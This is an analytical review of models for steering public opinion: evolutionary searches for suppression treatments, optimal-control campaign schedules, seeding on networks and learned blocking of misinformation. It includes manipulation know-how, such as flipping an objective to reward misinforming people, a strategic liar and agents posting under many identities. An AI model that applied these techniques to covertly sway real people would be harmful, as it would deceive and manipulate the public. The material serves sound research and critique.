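A planner using a model of how a view spreads can combine several measures at many possible strengths. There are too many combinations to try by hand, so an algorithm can search them. Hochreiter and Waldhauser worked through a complete example in *Zombie Politics*. In their model, everyone has an infection level from 0 to 1, and only people above 0.75 spread the view. They aimed to minimise the mean infection level.

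### Ten treatments

The planner has ten treatments, which stand for measures ranging from mild persuasion to threats of legal action. Each one works only on people whose degree of infection is within 10% of its target. A treatment for committed advocates does nothing for someone with slight doubts, and vice versa.

A mix is a list of ten doses between 0 and 1, one for each treatment. Each dose is the probability that any given person receives that treatment. The planner does not choose individuals, so much of the effort goes to people the treatment cannot affect. At a dose of 0.5, a treatment for levels between 0.8 and 1 would go to about 25 of the 50 people in the simulated society. It would work on only two or three, because only five people start in that band.

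With only five possible strengths for each treatment, there would be nearly ten million mixes. The best mix also changes from day to day as people move between bands.

### One generation of the genetic algorithm

A genetic algorithm keeps a set of candidate solutions, scores them and breeds new ones from those that score well. Hochreiter and Waldhauser's version holds 100 mixes and repeats these steps:

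1. **Scoring.** The algorithm applies a mix to a copy of the society as it stands that day, simulates one day of meetings and records the mean infection level. The lower the level, the better the mix.
2. **Selection.** It draws five mixes at random and puts the best of them in a breeding pool, then repeats the draw. A mix from the worse half wins only if all five come from that half, which happens about 3% of the time.
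3. **Crossing.** It picks pairs from the pool at random and averages their doses. Parents with doses of 0.2 and 0.6 for a treatment have a child with 0.4.
4. **Mutation.** With a probability of 0.05, it replaces a dose with a random number. Averaging can never produce a dose outside the parents' range, but mutation can.
5. **Copying.** The best mix passes unchanged into the next generation.

After 1, 5 or 25 generations, the algorithm must apply its best mix to the society itself. A day passes, new infections occur, and the search resumes on the changed population. At five generations a day, the algorithm simulates 500 trial days for every day that passes.

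### The cultural algorithm

The cultural algorithm makes more use of the best mix. After each generation, it copies that mix into a store called the belief space. Whenever two mixes breed, the stored mix replaces one parent, so every child is an average of the best mix and one other.

This pulls the candidates together quickly but makes them less varied. If the best mix has a dose of 0.5 for some treatment, a line of candidates that starts at 0.9 moves to 0.7, 0.6 and 0.55 in three generations, unless a mutation intervenes. Hochreiter and Waldhauser warn in *Revolutionary Algorithms* (2014) that when a problem keeps changing, an outdated belief space can keep the search away from better solutions. They propose running several groups of candidates, each with its own belief space, and letting candidates move to whichever group is improving fastest. The paper describes this method but does not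 test it.

### What the treatments achieved

The treated runs began with the same 50 people as the untreated ones, at a mean infection level of 0.25. Hochreiter and Waldhauser averaged ten runs for each setting. They give detailed results only for a virulence of 1. At that virulence, everyone in the untreated society was a spreader after 71 days.

| Generations per day | Lowest mean level, genetic | Lowest mean level, cultural | Day settled, genetic | Day settled, cultural |
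|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 141 | 139 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 122 | 90 |
| 25 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 28 | 28 |

A method has settled when the mean level first comes within 5% of that method's own final result. Hochreiter and Waldhauser prefer the cultural algorithm because it settled 32 days earlier at five generations a day, but the two methods were almost level at the other settings. The 32-day lead is also uncertain, because 5% of 0.13 is 0.0065, which is smaller than the typical deviation between runs (0.01 for the genetic algorithm and 0.02 for the cultural one). When a curve is nearly flat, a small random movement can shift the settling day by weeks. The paper gives no margin of error for the settling days.

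They report a mean level of 0.81 for the untreated society and 0.13 for the treated one, but these are different statistics, and comparing them exaggerates the effect of treatment. The 0.13 is the lowest level reached, while the 0.81 is probably an average over a whole run. If the mean level averaged 0.48 until the last non-spreader disappeared and then stayed close to 1 until day 200, the average would be about 0.82. The same assumption gives 0.58 at the lower virulence, where they report 0.59. An untreated run is at its lowest on the first day, at 0.25, because the level can only rise after that, so treatment cut the lowest level from 0.25 to 0.13. More importantly, it prevented the takeover that happened in every untreated run.

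How much of this came from the search is less clear. With one generation a day the algorithms barely search, yet they reached 0.16, achieving three quarters of the fall from 0.25 to 0.13. In a society of 50, the remaining 0.03 is equivalent to moving two people from 0.75 to 0. The algorithms were compared only with no treatment, so we can't tell whether either would beat a simple rule, such as giving all ten treatments at the same dose.

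Hochreiter and Waldhauser also state no cost for a dose and no limit on the total. If there were neither, the planner could set all ten doses close to 1 without searching. They compare the task to the knapsack problem, in which someone packs the most valuable items into a bag of limited size, so their software may well impose a limit, such as one treatment per person per day. Without knowing the limit, a reader cannot judge how hard the problem was.

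### Why the view survives

Neither algorithm eradicated the view. Hochreiter and Waldhauser expect that if treatment had stopped after day 200, the view would have spread again and eventually taken over. Only spreaders can raise anyone's level, so at least one must have remained.

A mean level of 0.13 across 50 people is a total of 6.5, which allows at most eight people above 0.75, and the society started with five. Five spreaders at 0.9 and 45 other people at about 0.04 would give a mean of 0.13, so the treatments may have lowered the levels of the mild majority without converting any spreaders.

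Both methods reached the same lowest level, and raising the limit from 25 to 50 generations a day made a negligible difference, so the search had probably found about the best mix that its scoring could identify. Hochreiter and Waldhauser's results suggest that the task does not need a more powerful algorithm, although they conclude that it does.

The scoring may be the problem, because it measures only the change in the mean over one day. Suppose a planner can use one treatment a day on everybody, and each treatment lowers the people in its band by 0.1. If the 45 mild people are evenly spread between 0 and 0.35, a treatment for levels from 0.1 to 0.3 affects about 26 of them and cuts the mean by 0.05. A treatment for levels from 0.8 to 1 affects the five spreaders and cuts the mean by only 0.01, so the algorithm would choose the first. But two days of the treatment for spreaders, followed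 by one day of a treatment for levels from 0.7 to 0.9, would take all five below 0.75 and end the spread permanently.

A planner could score each mix by the number of spreaders left, or by the mean level a month later. The second score would take about 30 times as much computing, because it requires simulating a month for every mix.

### Scoring needs a copy of the population

The algorithms never received the share of people whom each treatment could help, and Hochreiter and Waldhauser point out that a real planner would not know it either. But the algorithms scored every mix on an exact copy of the society, which a real planner does not have. Testing a treatment on the copy and measuring how far the mean falls gives an algorithm, in effect, the same information.

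Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested one possible substitute in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* They had language models imitate individual members of a survey panel, using each person's background and answers from before 2023, and compared the imitations with the same people's later answers. The imitations improved the match with the overall distribution of answers, especially on subjects tied to stable traits and values, but were still limited in predicting individuals' answers.

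To choose an untargeted mix of treatments, a planner needs little more than the overall distribution of attitudes, meaning how many people are in each band. But a campaign tries to change attitudes, and the imitations did best where attitudes change least.

Chance also affects the scores. Suppose ten people are in a treatment's band and the treatment lowers each person it reaches by 0.1. A dose of 0.6 reaches six of them on average and a dose of 0.5 reaches five. In a single trial, the weaker dose scores better about a quarter of the time. The usual remedy, which *Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms in Dynamic and Stochastic Environments* (2018) describes, is to repeat each trial and average the scores. With 25 repeats, the weaker dose would score better only about 1% of the time, but the trials would take 25 times as much computation. Hochreiter and Waldhauser do not mention repeating trials.

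Newer systems use language models to simulate the population. In *PolicySim* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), models trained on Twitter data simulate the users, and an algorithm adjusts what each user sees. The simulated users matched the real users' type of action, such as posting or retweeting, 66% of the time, compared with 36% for random choices. In one experiment, 20% of users began by posting a false claim. The claim's final reach was 40% with no adaptive control and 24% with PolicySim's algorithm. It was 26% and 30% with two simpler adaptive methods, so most of the reduction came from adjusting to feedback rather than from the particular method.

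In *EvoCorps*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) use a team of language-model agents that posts replies in a simulated forum, measures how the average extremity and mood of the comments change, and records which actions worked, so the team does not need a copy to score actions in advance. The forum had 50 ordinary users and a group of hostile accounts that amplified extreme versions of the news. Over 30 steps, the extremity of ordinary users' comments rose from about 19% to 31% with the team and to 45% without it. When they removed the agents that repeated the team's message under many identities, extremity reached 43%, so most of the benefit depended on those agents.

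The forum's users are also language models, which Lin and colleagues acknowledge tend to be compliant. They argue that this bias cancels out because every condition uses the same models. But the team's extra messages appear in only one condition, so the bias would not cancel out if the simulated users tend to agree with whoever writes to them most.

### Whether force backfires

Hochreiter and Waldhauser conclude that meeting opposing attitudes with maximum force "is bound to produce negative consequences". In their example, a company threatens to sue a customer who harshly criticised it on its Facebook page, and other users who find the threat excessive join in the criticism.

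Nothing in the model as they describe it produces this effect. A treatment given to someone outside its band has no benefit, but they don't describe it as harmful. They also did not simulate maximum doses. The claim is plausible, but it comes from the examples that motivated the study, not its results.

Adding a backlash to the model would be easy. Suppose a legal threat lowers the level of each of the five spreaders by 0.1 and raises that of each of the 45 mild people by 0.05. Sending the threat to everyone would raise the mean level by 0.035. But that result would follow directly from the assumed 0.05, and only experiments on people can show whether the true figure is 0.05, zero or negative.

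Lin and colleagues also leave out backlash, and they warn that real users may resist an intervention simply because a machine produced it. The omission matters more in a search than in an ordinary simulation, because the algorithm will tend to recommend heavy treatment if the model includes no costs or side effects that lower its score.

### Reversing the objective

To promote a view instead of suppressing it, a planner changes one instruction so that the algorithm keeps the mixes with the highest mean infection level. The scoring, selection, crossing and mutation stay the same. Hochreiter and Waldhauser's treatments only lower people's levels, so the best mix would then be ten doses of zero. A promoter would replace these treatments with ones that raise levels, such as adverts. In PolicySim, the algorithm earns a reward when a user stops being misinformed, and reversing one subtraction would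 reward it for misinforming people.

In Hochreiter and Waldhauser's model, suppressing an opinion is harder than promoting it. Nobody recovers without treatment, so a single spreader is enough to convert everyone eventually. A suppressor can stop treating people only after bringing every spreader below the 0.75 threshold, whereas a promoter who starts with no spreaders needs to push only one person above it. If each effective message adds 0.05, pushing someone from 0.35 past the threshold takes nine such messages.

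Suppose there are 50 spreaders and a course of treatment has a 95% chance of working on each. The chance that it works on all 50 is 0.95^50, or about 8%. A promoter whose messages have only a 5% chance of converting each of 50 people has a 92% chance of converting at least one. Even if the suppressor treats all 50 spreaders successfully, nobody becomes immune, so the promoter can try again.

Other rules of contagion can reverse this advantage. When people forget old exposures, as in Dodds and Watts's model, a small group of spreaders may die out without any intervention. In their example, the promoter has to convert more than about 17.5% of the population, while the suppressor only has to bring the share of spreaders below that tipping point.

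If people average their views, promotion and suppression are the same calculation. Abebe, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), in *Opinion Dynamics with Varying Susceptibility to Persuasion*, proved this for a planner who changes how open people are to influence and leaves their own views alone. In their model, person i's opinion follows

x_i(t + 1) = α_i s_i + (1 − α_i) × (the average of x_j(t) over i's contacts)

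where s_i is the person's own view, from 0 to 1, and α_i (alpha) is their resistance to other people's. Suppose Anna's own view is 0.2, Ben's is 0.8, and both have a resistance of 0.5. They settle at 0.4 and 0.6. If the planner makes Ben immovable and Anna almost completely open, both end up at about 0.8. If the planner does the opposite, both end up at about 0.2.

The proof replaces every view s_i with 1 − s_i, which changes every final opinion from x to 1 − x. The resistances that minimise the total for the reversed views therefore maximise it for the original ones, so a planner can use the same program for either goal.

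An algorithm may be able to shift the average opinion further in one direction than the other. Abebe and colleagues applied the method to a Twitter network of 548 people, using estimates of their real opinions on an election in Delhi. People's own views averaged 0.63. The program could lower the average final opinion to 0.21 but raise it only to 0.66.

Optimising for one outcome can also shift attitudes that the objective does not cover. In another PolicySim experiment, Huang and colleagues set the algorithm to increase exchanges between simulated users with opposing views on anti-abortion legislation, without making the exchanges more toxic. The share of such exchanges rose from 4% to 56%, and toxicity fell. The average attitude also moved towards support for the legislation, from 0.01 to 0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1, although the objective did not reward a move in either direction.

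## Choosing the strength and timing of a campaign

Hochreiter and Waldhauser's algorithms scored each mix of treatments by its effect the next day. Planning a campaign with a deadline, such as an election, is harder because effort today also changes how well later effort works. In optimal control, the branch of mathematics that deals with this problem, the planner models how the population changes, states an objective and works out the best strength of the intervention at every moment.

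### A campaign with a deadline

Kandhway and Kuri (2014), in *How to Run a Campaign*, add a campaign to the SIS model. The infected are now people who are talking about the campaign's subject, and i is their share of the population. The model becomes

di/dt = βi(1 − i) − γi + u(1 − i)

The first two terms are the usual ones for spread and recovery. In the last term, u is the campaign's effort, the fraction of not-yet-engaged people it recruits per unit of time. Kandhway and Kuri don't name the unit, but a week is convenient. If 10% of people are engaged and u is 0.03, the campaign recruits 2.7% of the population a week.

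The planner wants the highest value of

score = i(T) − ∫ b·u² dt

where T is the deadline and b sets the price of effort. Only the engaged share at the deadline counts, as it would on polling day. Because u is squared, doubling the effort quadruples its cost, which discourages short bursts. In the main example b is 15, so recruiting at 3% a week for five weeks costs 15 × 0.03² × 5 = 0.0675. That cancels out the benefit of having 6.75% of the population engaged at the deadline. The effort can't exceed 0.06.

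### The value of one more engaged person

Trying every possible schedule of effort is impossible. Pontryagin's principle avoids this search by using a value V, called the adjoint variable, which measures how much one more engaged person at a given moment would add to the number engaged at the deadline. If V is 2 today, one extra person engaged today means two extra people engaged at the deadline.

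Once V is known, choosing the effort is easy. An effort of u recruits u(1 − i) people, each worth V, and costs b·u². The difference is largest when

u = V(1 − i)/(2b)

or at the upper limit, if this formula exceeds it. So the planner should push harder when each recruit is worth more, when more people remain to be recruited and when effort is cheap.

V itself follows from the model. At the deadline it is exactly 1, since an extra engaged person then simply adds one to the total. Before the deadline it changes according to

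dV/dt = −V × [β(1 − 2i) − γ − u]

The bracket is the rate at which a lead of one extra engaged person grows. The extra person converts others at the rate β(1 − i). Others might have converted the extra person anyway, which subtracts βi, and so might the campaign, which subtracts u. The extra person also loses interest at the rate γ, which is subtracted too. The minus sign in front of the bracket appears because a lead that is about to grow is worth more now than later.

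The equation for i has a known starting value, and the equation for V has a known final value. Kandhway and Kuri solve them together by guessing the starting value of V, running both equations forward, and adjusting the guess until V ends at 1. They prove that a best plan always exists, and that it is the only one if the deadline is close enough.

### Early or late

Suppose β is 1 and γ is 0.1 per week, which gives an R0 of 10, and 1% of people are engaged at the start of a five-week campaign. Solving the equations gives a V of about 2.3 at the start, so the plan begins at the maximum effort of 0.06 and stays there for about two days. Effort halves by about the end of the first week and is down to 0.01 before the end of the third. V falls to about 0.5 after three weeks, because anyone an extra person might convert by then would probably hear from somebody else before the deadline. It then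 climbs back to 1, but few people are left to recruit.

If the message hardly spreads by itself, with β at 0.03 and an R0 of 0.3, the bracket is negative throughout the campaign. A lead shrinks because recruits lose interest faster than they find replacements, so someone recruited on the first day is worth only about 0.6 at the deadline. The best effort therefore rises over the five weeks, from 0.020 to 0.030. Kandhway and Kuri also find that effort should come early when R0 is well above 1 and, in the SIS model, should increase towards the deadline when R0 is below 1.

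Competition is another reason to wait. *Competition, Switching, and Control in Coupled Adoption-Opinion Dynamics* (Alutto, Dabbene and colleagues, 2026) models rival products whose users can become dissatisfied and switch. The planner has a fixed budget and can improve people's opinion of one product. In a simulation with ten communities, five products and 300 time steps, the plan derived from Pontryagin's principle concentrated effort near the end, because early adopters would have had time to grow dissatisfied and leave. Effort in the last step is useless, however, because a change of opinion takes two steps to affect adoption. When the objective was instead total adoption of all five products over the whole period, effort went first to the most responsive products and then shifted as their adoption levelled off. Alutto and colleagues warn that their method may not find the best plan and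 that they have not tested the model against data.

### How much the best plan gains

Kandhway and Kuri compared their plan with no effort and with a constant effort of half the maximum, and they present the results as curves. The table shows rounded percentages of the population, calculated by solving their equations with the R0 of 10 used above.

| Engaged at the start | Effort | Engaged at the deadline | Cost of effort | Score |
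|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 45.3 | 0 | 45.3 |
| 1% | Constant | 75.3 | 6.8 | 68.5 |
| 1% | Optimal | 76.7 | 5.0 | 71.7 |
| 10% | None | 82.7 | 0 | 82.7 |
| 10% | Constant | 85.4 | 6.8 | 78.6 |
| 10% | Optimal | 83.6 | 0.4 | 83.1 |

With 1% engaged at the start, nearly all of the benefit comes from running a campaign at all, and optimal timing adds only about three points to the score of a constant effort. With 10% engaged, the message spreads so well that a constant effort does worse than doing nothing, and the best plan is to do very little. Kandhway and Kuri conclude that planning helps most in campaigns for less viral subjects, such as a film by a newcomer rather than one by a famous director.

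Some models also use spreading rates that change during the campaign. Interest might rise as an election approaches, fade after a product launch, or go up and down like the demand for cinema tickets. The best schedule can differ considerably between these cases, so a planner would need to forecast public interest before choosing one.

### Paying people to spread the word

In their SIR version, Kandhway and Kuri give the planner a second tool, an incentive, such as a discount for referring friends, for people who are already spreading the message. The incentive raises the spreading rate from β to β + u₂. The score now counts everyone who has heard the message by the deadline, including those who have lost interest.

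An incentive that raises β by u₂ adds u₂·s·i recruits a week, so it needs both people spreading the message (i) and people who have not yet heard it (s). Raising β by 0.1 reaches an extra 0.1% of the population a week when 1% are spreading the message and nearly everyone else has yet to hear it, but an extra 2% when 40% are spreading it and half have not heard it. In one example with a high R0, the best plan starts with direct recruitment and adds the incentive later.

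The published rule for the incentive appears to contain an error. The same reasoning as before gives an effort of V·s·i/(2c), where c is the price of the incentive and V is the value of one more person hearing the message. The printed formula has i − s in place of i, which keeps the incentive at zero until spreaders outnumber the people who haven't heard. Probably because of this error, Kandhway and Kuri conclude that a campaign with an R0 of 0.3 should never offer incentives. In their example, 10% of people are spreading at the deadline, 88% have not heard and c is 1. The corrected rule then gives a small incentive of 0.044, compared with their maximum of 0.3.

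### Suppression as the same problem

Most earlier work of this kind aimed to contain diseases or computer viruses. To suppress a view, the planner changes the sign of i(T) in the score and replaces recruitment with persuading engaged people to stop, at a rate u:

di/dt = βi(1 − i) − γi − ui

V now measures the harm that one more engaged person causes by the deadline, and the best effort is V·i/(2b). When a view is spreading well, V is large early on, but i is small because there are few advocates to persuade. These effects nearly cancel, so the best effort changes much less over time than V does.

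With the earlier values (an R0 of 10, 1% engaged, b at 15), the effort only doubles over the five weeks, from about 0.75% to 1.5% of the engaged a week. This barely lowers the engaged share at the deadline, from 45.3% to 44.0%. If the effort cost a tenth as much, the share would fall to about 35%. A promoter facing the full cost raises the share to 76.7%.

The pricing explains much of this gap. In the model, reaching 1% of the engaged costs the same as reaching 1% of everyone else. On the first day, the same spending therefore reaches one person in 10,000 for the suppressor and 99 in 10,000 for the promoter. If the price depended on how many people the planner reached, early suppression would be much cheaper, provided the planner could find the advocates.

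### Pulling opinions towards a target

When opinions lie on a scale, the planner can aim at a particular position. Estrada and colleagues describe a model in which the planner acts on every person's opinion x directly, as targeted advertising might. Besides the influence of other people, each opinion then changes at the rate

(target − x)/k

where k is larger when effort is more expensive. People far from the target get the strongest push.

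Albi, Calzola and Piu (2025), in *Control of kinetic opinion dynamics in popularity-adaptive social networks*, derive this rule from an objective that covers one meeting at a time. At each meeting, the planner minimises the squared distance between the person's next opinion and the target, plus a weight times the squared effort. This takes far less computing than planning the whole campaign, but it may not give the best plan over a longer period.

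If mutual influence leaves the average opinion unchanged, only the planner can move it, and the gap between the average and the target shrinks by a factor of e, about 2.7, every k time units. For example, with a k of ten weeks, an average of −0.2 and a target of 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, the gap shrinks from 0.7 to 0.26 after ten weeks, 0.09 after twenty and 0.03 after thirty, when the average is 0.47. If everyone starts at −0.2, about 86% of the total cost falls in the first ten weeks, because cost depends on the square of the planner's push, which weakens as the gap closes.

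This kind of control is so effective partly because the model assumes that nobody can ignore the pull, even under bounded confidence. The pull represents a change in opinion that the planner has achieved, but the model doesn't explain how. Even so, Estrada and colleagues report that simulated populations took much longer to reach an extreme target such as 0.95.

The form of the objective also affects whom the planner targets. Penalising the square of each push favours small pushes for everyone. If the penalty is instead proportional to the size of each push, the best plan may leave many people alone and concentrate on a few. Estrada and colleagues note that this may be more realistic, but it is harder to compute.

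### Working through leaders, links and lies

A planner who can't reach everyone might work through leaders, such as paid influencers. If the planner can pull only a quarter of the population and everyone influences everyone else equally, the pull on the average opinion is about a quarter as strong. The gap in the example above would then take roughly forty weeks to shrink by a factor of e, instead of ten.

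When people listen only to views close to their own (bounded confidence), leaders also risk moving too far from some people to influence them. Düring and Wright (2025), in *PDE-constrained optimal control of a leader-follower opinion formation model*, computed the best behaviour for leaders who had to bring opinions to −0.5 when people listened only to views within 0.5 of their own. The leaders moved quickly to −0.5 and most followers joined them, but a group settled near 0.8. Leaders at −0.5 cannot influence anyone above 0, and Düring and Wright suggest that they moved too fast and left this group behind.

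The first objective counted both the leaders' and the followers' distance from the target. When Düring and Wright counted only the followers, the group at 0.8 became smaller but did not disappear. The choice of objective mattered more in a variant where followers moved away from leaders. When the objective counted both groups, the leaders gathered at the target and the followers hardly changed from the uncontrolled case. When it counted only the followers, the leaders behaved very differently and drove the followers to the target.

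A planner can change who hears whom without expressing any opinion, for instance by adjusting how many people see a post. In a model by Estrada and colleagues, the best plan for each link at any moment is to strengthen it at full speed, weaken it at full speed or leave it alone. The planner connects people to those who will draw them towards the target and cuts links that would carry them past it.

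Changing links is a weaker tool than the direct pull because people still only average one another's views. The target must always lie between the lowest and highest opinions in the population, and if everyone's opinion moves past it, the planner can't bring them back. If a gap in opinions wider than the confidence distance opens up, the population splits permanently. The calculation is also large, because the planner must choose a schedule for every possible link, and a hundred people have 9,900 of them, counting each direction separately.

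In another model that Estrada and colleagues review, the planner is a member of the population who lies about his own opinion, telling each person something different. When the penalty for lying is small, the liar can unite people who would otherwise have split into clusters. Two liars with different goals can help each other unintentionally. A liar who faces a large penalty does better when a stronger liar is also active, because the stronger one moves people into the weaker one's range.

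### A small campaign that is very hard to plan

Kandhway and Kuri's equations take a computer only a few seconds to solve. *Optimal Opinion Control* (Hegselmann, König and colleagues, 2015) shows that bounded confidence can make a much smaller problem far harder. Eleven voters start at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. In each period they follow Hegselmann and Krause's rule, moving to the average of all opinions within 0.15 of their own. One strategic agent can state any opinion once per period, and voters treat it as one more opinion. The aim is to have as many voters as possible between 0.375 and 0.625 at the end, where they would choose a party at 0.5 over rivals at 0.25 and 0.75.

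Three voters are in that range from the start. The nearest voter outside it is at 0.3, and the agent pulls that voter hardest by stating an opinion exactly 0.15 away, at 0.45. The voter then averages 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.45 and moves to 0.3375, which is still outside the range. In the second period the agent states 0.4875, again exactly 0.15 away. Another voter has also moved to 0.4875, so the target voter averages five opinions and reaches 0.385. This gives the agent four voters, the most that anyone can win in two periods.

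If a tiny rounding error makes a computer treat 0.4875 as slightly too far away, the target voter hears neither the agent nor that other voter and moves to 0.317 instead of 0.385. The best plans tend to rely on opinions that are only just close enough for a voter to hear, because the pull is strongest there. Hegselmann and colleagues at first believed they had a ten-period plan that won ten voters, but it won four when they recalculated it with exact fractions.

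The problem is hard partly because a slight change in the stated opinion can change who listens to whom, which affects every later period. In Kandhway and Kuri's model, by contrast, a slightly different effort gives a slightly different result, so a planner can improve a schedule step by step. Counting only the voters within the range also hides progress, since a voter just outside it scores the same as one at 0.

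The agent cannot build a long plan by extending a short one. In one of the researchers' random test cases, the agent could win five voters by the second period but at most three by the third. When the agent planned only three to five periods ahead and replanned each time, it won six to eight voters in ten periods.

Commercial optimisation software solved the version with ordinary weighted averaging within seconds. For the bounded confidence version, the software needed more than 32 hours to prove that a campaign of six periods can win at most six voters. The best result for seven, eight and nine periods is still unknown, but it lies between eight and eleven voters.

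Hegselmann and colleagues also tried a genetic algorithm, the kind of search that Hochreiter and Waldhauser used, with 500 plans over 250 generations. When plans were scored on the number of voters won, the search got stuck at eight. Giving partial credit for the nearest voter outside the range raised this to nine, but only with careful tuning. Crossing and mutation work best when plans similar to a good plan are also good, which is seldom the case here.

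A simpler method did better. In each period, the agent either pulled one of the eleven voters as hard as possible or stood at 0.5. This gives about 62 billion possible ten-period plans, and one of them wins all eleven voters. That plan pulls voters from all parts of the scale in no obvious order, so a campaign manager would be unlikely to think of it.

### When the estimates are wrong

Kandhway and Kuri acknowledge that the spreading and recovery rates are hard to estimate for a real campaign, and they leave the effect of errors to future research. Their equations can give some idea of that effect. The table shows the score, in percent of the population, when the planner prepares for the right spreading rate and for the wrong one. The other values are the same as before, with 1% engaged at the start.

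| True spreading rate | Plan made for the true rate | Plan made for the other rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (R0 = 10) | 71.7 | 66.6 |
| 0.03 (R0 = 0.3) | 5.9 | 3.1 |

The plan for the high rate starts hard and eases off, while the plan for the low rate starts gently and builds up. Wrong timing makes the result a few points worse, even though the high rate is more than thirty times the low one. Either plan is much better than no campaign when the message spreads well.

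The error in the forecast is far worse. A planner who believes the spreading rate β is 1 expects 76.7% of people to be engaged at the deadline. If β is really 0.03, the same effort leaves 8.1% engaged. The planner can't detect this error from the calculation, which takes β as given, and fitting a curve to counts of posts is a poor way to estimate it.

Errors matter less when the planner keeps measuring opinions. Kandhway and Kuri's schedule is fixed in advance, whereas the pull towards a target depends on each person's current opinion, so it adjusts for a wrong guess about where people started. This requires up-to-date knowledge of individual opinions, which few campaigns have. Even very good measurements might not be enough in the eleven-voter problem, where the plan lost six of its ten voters because of a rounding error. Surveys measure attitudes far less precisely than a computer stores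 numbers.

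## Choosing whom to reach

Kandhway and Kuri's campaign recruits a share of the population without regard to who those people are. On a network, some people can pass a message to far more others than most can, so a planner with a small budget must also decide who receives it first. This choice is called seeding, and the first recipients are the seeds.

### Influence maximisation

Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2003), in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network*, formulated seeding as a precise problem called influence maximisation. Given a network and a number k, the planner must choose which k people to persuade first so that the expected final number of persuaded people is as large as possible. The problem came from viral marketing, in which a company gives free samples to a few customers and hopes they will recommend the product to others.

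In one of their two basic models, the independent cascade, each newly persuaded person gets a single chance to persuade each contact. The chance of success can differ from link to link. The process runs until nobody new is persuaded.

Checking every possible set of seeds is impractical, since there are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to choose ten people from 1,000. Kempe and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. They proposed a greedy method that first picks the person with the largest expected reach, then repeatedly adds whoever most increases the group's expected reach, until it has k people.

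The second person it picks need not be the one with the second-most followers. Suppose Ann has six followers, Bea has five and Carl has four. Bea's followers all follow Ann too, while Carl's follow only him. A persuaded person persuades each follower with probability 1/2, and the followers have no followers of their own.

| Seeds | Expected number persuaded |
|---|---|
| Ann | 4 |
| Bea | 3.5 |
| Carl | 3 |
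| Ann and Bea | 6.25 |
| Ann and Carl | 7 |

Bea would reach 3.5 people on her own, including herself, but she adds only 2.25 to Ann's total because Ann may already have persuaded the followers they share. Carl adds 3 whether or not Ann is chosen, so the greedy method picks Ann and then Carl. A planner who chose by number of followers would have picked Bea instead of Carl.

### Why the greedy method is never far off

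Bea's smaller contribution is an example of diminishing returns: a person never adds more to a large group of seeds than to a smaller group within it. Kempe and colleagues proved that the independent cascade always has this property. They imagined tossing the coin for every link before the cascade starts. The tosses determine which links work, and a person is persuaded exactly when a path of working links leads to them from a seed. A new seed adds only the people it can reach whom no existing seed can reach, and having more existing seeds never increases their number. Since this holds for every possible result of the coin tosses, it also holds on average.

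Diminishing returns guarantee that the greedy method reaches at least 63% as many people as the best possible choice. Suppose the best k people would reach 100 and the planner's current seeds reach 40. Adding all k of the best people to the current seeds would reach at least 60 more. Because of diminishing returns, the gains from adding each of them separately total at least 60, so at least one of them would add 60/k or more. The greedy method picks whoever adds the most, so each pick closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap.

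After k picks, the gap between the greedy method's result and the best possible result with k seeds is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of its original size. The method therefore achieves at least 75% of the best result with two seeds and 65% with ten. This guarantee falls toward 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as k grows, but never below it.

The greedy method can still miss the best choice. Suppose persuasion always works, and two seeds can be chosen from three accounts that have twelve followers between them. The first two accounts have six followers each and none in common. The third has eight, four of whom also follow the first account and four the second. The greedy method picks the third account and then one of the others, reaching 12 people including the seeds. Choosing the first two accounts would reach 14.

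To choose ten seeds from 1,000 people, the greedy method needs fewer than 10,000 estimates of reach. Each estimate comes from many simulated cascades, and the sampling error slightly weakens the method's guarantee. In experiments on large networks of scientific collaboration, Kempe and colleagues found that the greedy method clearly beat picking the best-connected or most central people.

The guarantee applies to reach in the model, so its value depends on how accurately the planner estimates each person's chance of persuading each contact. It also depends on diminishing returns, which can fail in a complex contagion. If everyone needs to hear from two contacts before they are persuaded, a single seed persuades nobody else, but a second may set off a cascade and so add more than the first. Kempe and colleagues showed that when everyone has a known, fixed threshold, such as half of their contacts,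 no efficient method can guarantee even a rough approximation, assuming P ≠ NP, a widely believed conjecture in computer science. The guarantee still holds in their other basic model, where thresholds are random and unknown to the planner.

### Choosing whom to shield

A planner who wants to stop a message, rather than spread one, must choose whom to protect before it arrives. *Towards Effective Planning Strategies for Dynamic Opinion Networks* (Muppasani, Nag et al., 2024) lists three approaches from earlier work: removing people from the network, cutting links and spreading accurate information. It notes that censoring posts may violate users' rights.

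The best person to shield is often not the one with the most followers. Suppose Dan starts a false rumour that everyone who hears it believes and repeats. Eve and Fay follow Dan. Eve has five followers, who have none of their own. Fay's only follower is Gus, who has twenty. A planner who can shield one person before the rumour spreads should choose Fay, because that also keeps the rumour from Gus and his followers. Shielding Fay protects 22 people, compared with 21 for Gus and 6 for Eve.

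The answer changes if the planner can shield one person at every step. Shielding Fay first lets the rumour reach Eve, and the planner can then shield only one of Eve's five followers, so six people end up believing it, including Dan. Shielding Eve first lets the rumour reach Fay, but the planner can then shield Gus, so only Dan and Fay believe it. A planner who scores each move by its immediate effect would rate the two choices equally, since each leaves one more believer after the first step.

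### Planners that learn whom to block

Muppasani and colleagues trained neural networks to choose whom to reach. Opinions in their simulations run from −1 (misinformed) to 1 (accurately informed). Anyone below −0.95 spreads the misinformation to their contacts. At each step the planner sends accurate information to a limited number of those contacts. Anyone who rises above 0.95 is "blocked" and can no longer pick up the misinformation, but doesn't spread the accurate information either.

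Blocking someone can take several messages. A person who starts at 0 and moves 75% of the way to 1 with each message needs three, because the first two bring them only to 0.94. One message is enough if the person fully trusts it.

Muppasani and colleagues first tried supervised learning. A program simulated the effect of blocking each possible group of people, and a neural network learned to imitate its best choices. Choosing three people to block from 47 candidates means simulating 16,215 groups at every step, so this approach soon becomes impractical.

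They then used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and learns which situations lead to high rewards. They compared six rewards. The table gives the average share of people misinformed at the end of simulations on 50-person networks. One to three people were misinformed at the start, with four contacts at risk, and each message was fully trusted.

| What the reward encourages | One blocked per step | Two | Three |
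|---|---|---|---|
| Few people misinformed | 15.9% | 8.4% | 6.0% |
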